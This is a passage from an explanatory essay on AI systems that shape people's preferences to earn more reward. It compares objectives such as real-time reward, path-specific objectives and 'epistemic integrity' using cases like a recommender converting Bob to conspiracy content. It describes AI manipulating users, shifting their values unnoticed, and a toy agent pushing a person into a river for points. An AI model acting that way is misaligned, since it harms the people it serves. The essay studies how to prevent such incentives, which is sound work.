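Scoring content by Bob's final preferences is worse for him than using real-time reward, because converted Bob would rate even the first piece at +100. Converting him would then involve no loss and be worthwhile with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare replies after reading them. "Reflective endorsement", one of the conditions Kanwal and Tran propose, has the same weakness by itself because it depends on whether the person approves at the end. They combine it with the limits on influence.

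The strictest rule in the 2024 paper requires every version of the person to rate the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The table shows what each choice recommends for Bob, Derek and Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise.

| Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at each step (real-time reward) | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
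| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| Preferences as they would have evolved without the system | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| Final preferences | Convert | Push into poetry | Nudge |
| Those at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Every version must accept the outcome | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

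The rules in the last two rows avoid the obvious mistakes by recommending inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that the strictest rule would often do the same in real settings, because doing nothing always satisfies it.

The rule can also allow influence that looks harmful. In another of the 2024 examples, which the researchers admit is implausible, a man, Charlie, drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The anxiety lowers his rating of his situation from −1 to −5. The rule still permits this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and the anxious version would be anxious either way.

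### Ignoring one route to the reward

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more selective approach called path-specific objectives. These count an action's effect on the reward, except for any part that works by changing a delicate state, such as someone's preferences. To exclude that part, the designer replaces the preferences that the action would produce with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. The designer can make this estimate by holding current preferences fixed, applying a rule for how they usually drift, or simulating a trusted policy.

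In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it evaluates the short way as if the person were still there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way.

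This method holds Bob's current preferences fixed, so the system would not try to change them. It would not lock in his original preferences either, because it would start showing him conspiracy content if a friend converted him to conspiracy theories. But it would do the same if it had converted him by accident, for instance through a random recommendation during training.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Averaged over 100 runs, the method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with completely random recommendations. Removing the incentive protects people only if their preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do much harm. The researchers don't know how to prove that real people's preferences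 are stable.

Users can also reduce the gain themselves by using a service less. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, users who resisted drift lost the value they got from the content once they stopped clicking, but in the long run this was still the better choice for those who cared enough about keeping their original opinions.

### The personal trainer

In the table of recommendations, Bob and Diana have the same entry in every row because their cases have the same numbers and rules. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no objective that uses only those numbers and rules can give the right recommendation for both.

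Diana may have good reasons to rest, and a trainer that overrides them is being paternalistic, even if some readers think energised Diana is closer to the person she would like to be. But few people would object to all influence of this kind, since teachers, therapists and coaches are valuable partly because they change what people want. Kanwal and Tran add that leaving preferences alone can preserve harm when those preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

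One could object that the numbers are incomplete. If Diana had signed up for the trainer, or Bob had said that he feared being drawn into conspiracy theories, a good model would include this and the two cases would differ. Carroll and colleagues partly agree but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant as ratings. Their model also cannot directly record how people feel about being changed, because a person can rate what the system does in each state but not the move from one state to another.

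### Does converted Bob gain?

A defender of real-time reward could accept its results in both cases, arguing that each moment matters to the person living through it, so that person's rating at the time should count. Over ten steps, Bob's ratings add up to 800 if the system converts him and 100 if it leaves him alone. If those ratings are right, he gains from the conversion, and a critic who overrules him is substituting their own preferences for his.

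This argument assumes that we can add up ratings from different times to measure how well someone's life goes, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that a point from converted Bob is worth as much as a point from Bob as he was. Suppose instead that it is worth only a fraction w as much. At γ = 0.9, converting him is then worth 900w − 100 and leaving him alone is worth 100, so converting him is still better if w is above 0.22. A critic of the second assumption therefore has to argue that w is below 0.22, or that the two Bobs' points can't be compared at all.

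The stronger reply to the defender comes from the earlier example, in which a person gives higher ratings after being influenced but would rather, both before and after, that the system did nothing. In this case, pursuing the objective means going against the person's judgement at every moment, so the defender can't say that it respects that judgement.

The condition that the ratings are right is also hard to meet, because ratings reflect moods and mistaken beliefs as well as preferences. People may also fail to notice a change in themselves. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which offered no recommendation. With all three, participants' priorities shifted on average towards a more personal focus. The shift was temporary, and participants' favourable ratings did not reveal it.

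### Judging how the change came about

Several recent proposals look at how a person's preferences changed instead of the reward that followed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from careful thought about all the information, and may sometimes ignore illegitimate ones. To apply this, a developer has to know why someone's preferences changed, which their ratings alone don't show.

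*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for deciding whether a conversation with an AI system has distorted someone's values. Helping a person express values they already held doesn't count as distortion, and neither does correcting a factual mistake if the person's values then change naturally. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar rule that language models may influence people through evidence, demonstration and argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

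Kanwal and Tran's version, "epistemic integrity", requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape their preferences. Unlike the objectives in the table, this condition can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy content would probably give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The condition covers only factual beliefs, so it would not help if a system moved someone from one moral or political outlook to another.

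Rules about which methods a system may use do not remove the pay-off from changing preferences. A system limited to honest arguments can still gain by choosing to present the ones that lead to profitable tastes. Such rules can slow the shaping, which raises the break-even discount factor. But a system with γ = 0.9 would still convert Bob if honest persuasion took five steps instead of one, with the same loss at each step.

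*Position*, the 2026 paper that criticises training chatbots on single sessions, argues that providers should offer an opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would decide whether the assistant should simply carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it. Developers would judge the mode by later outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards users' goals.

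This mode would make a system more patient, which usually strengthens the incentive to shape people. Its safety would therefore depend on what developers measured. Regret is a poor measure in Bob's case because he regrets nothing once converted. Progress towards goals he set before using the system would be a better measure because it is harder to improve by changing him.

Choosing the mode in advance would also supply information the ratings lack. Diana could ask for a coach when she has energy, which would give the trainer a reason to nudge her when she is tired. Bob could refuse to let a system change his political views. But advance consent would not protect Derek, because he would agree to the coaching that makes him a poet and find out only afterwards that he hated a poet's life.
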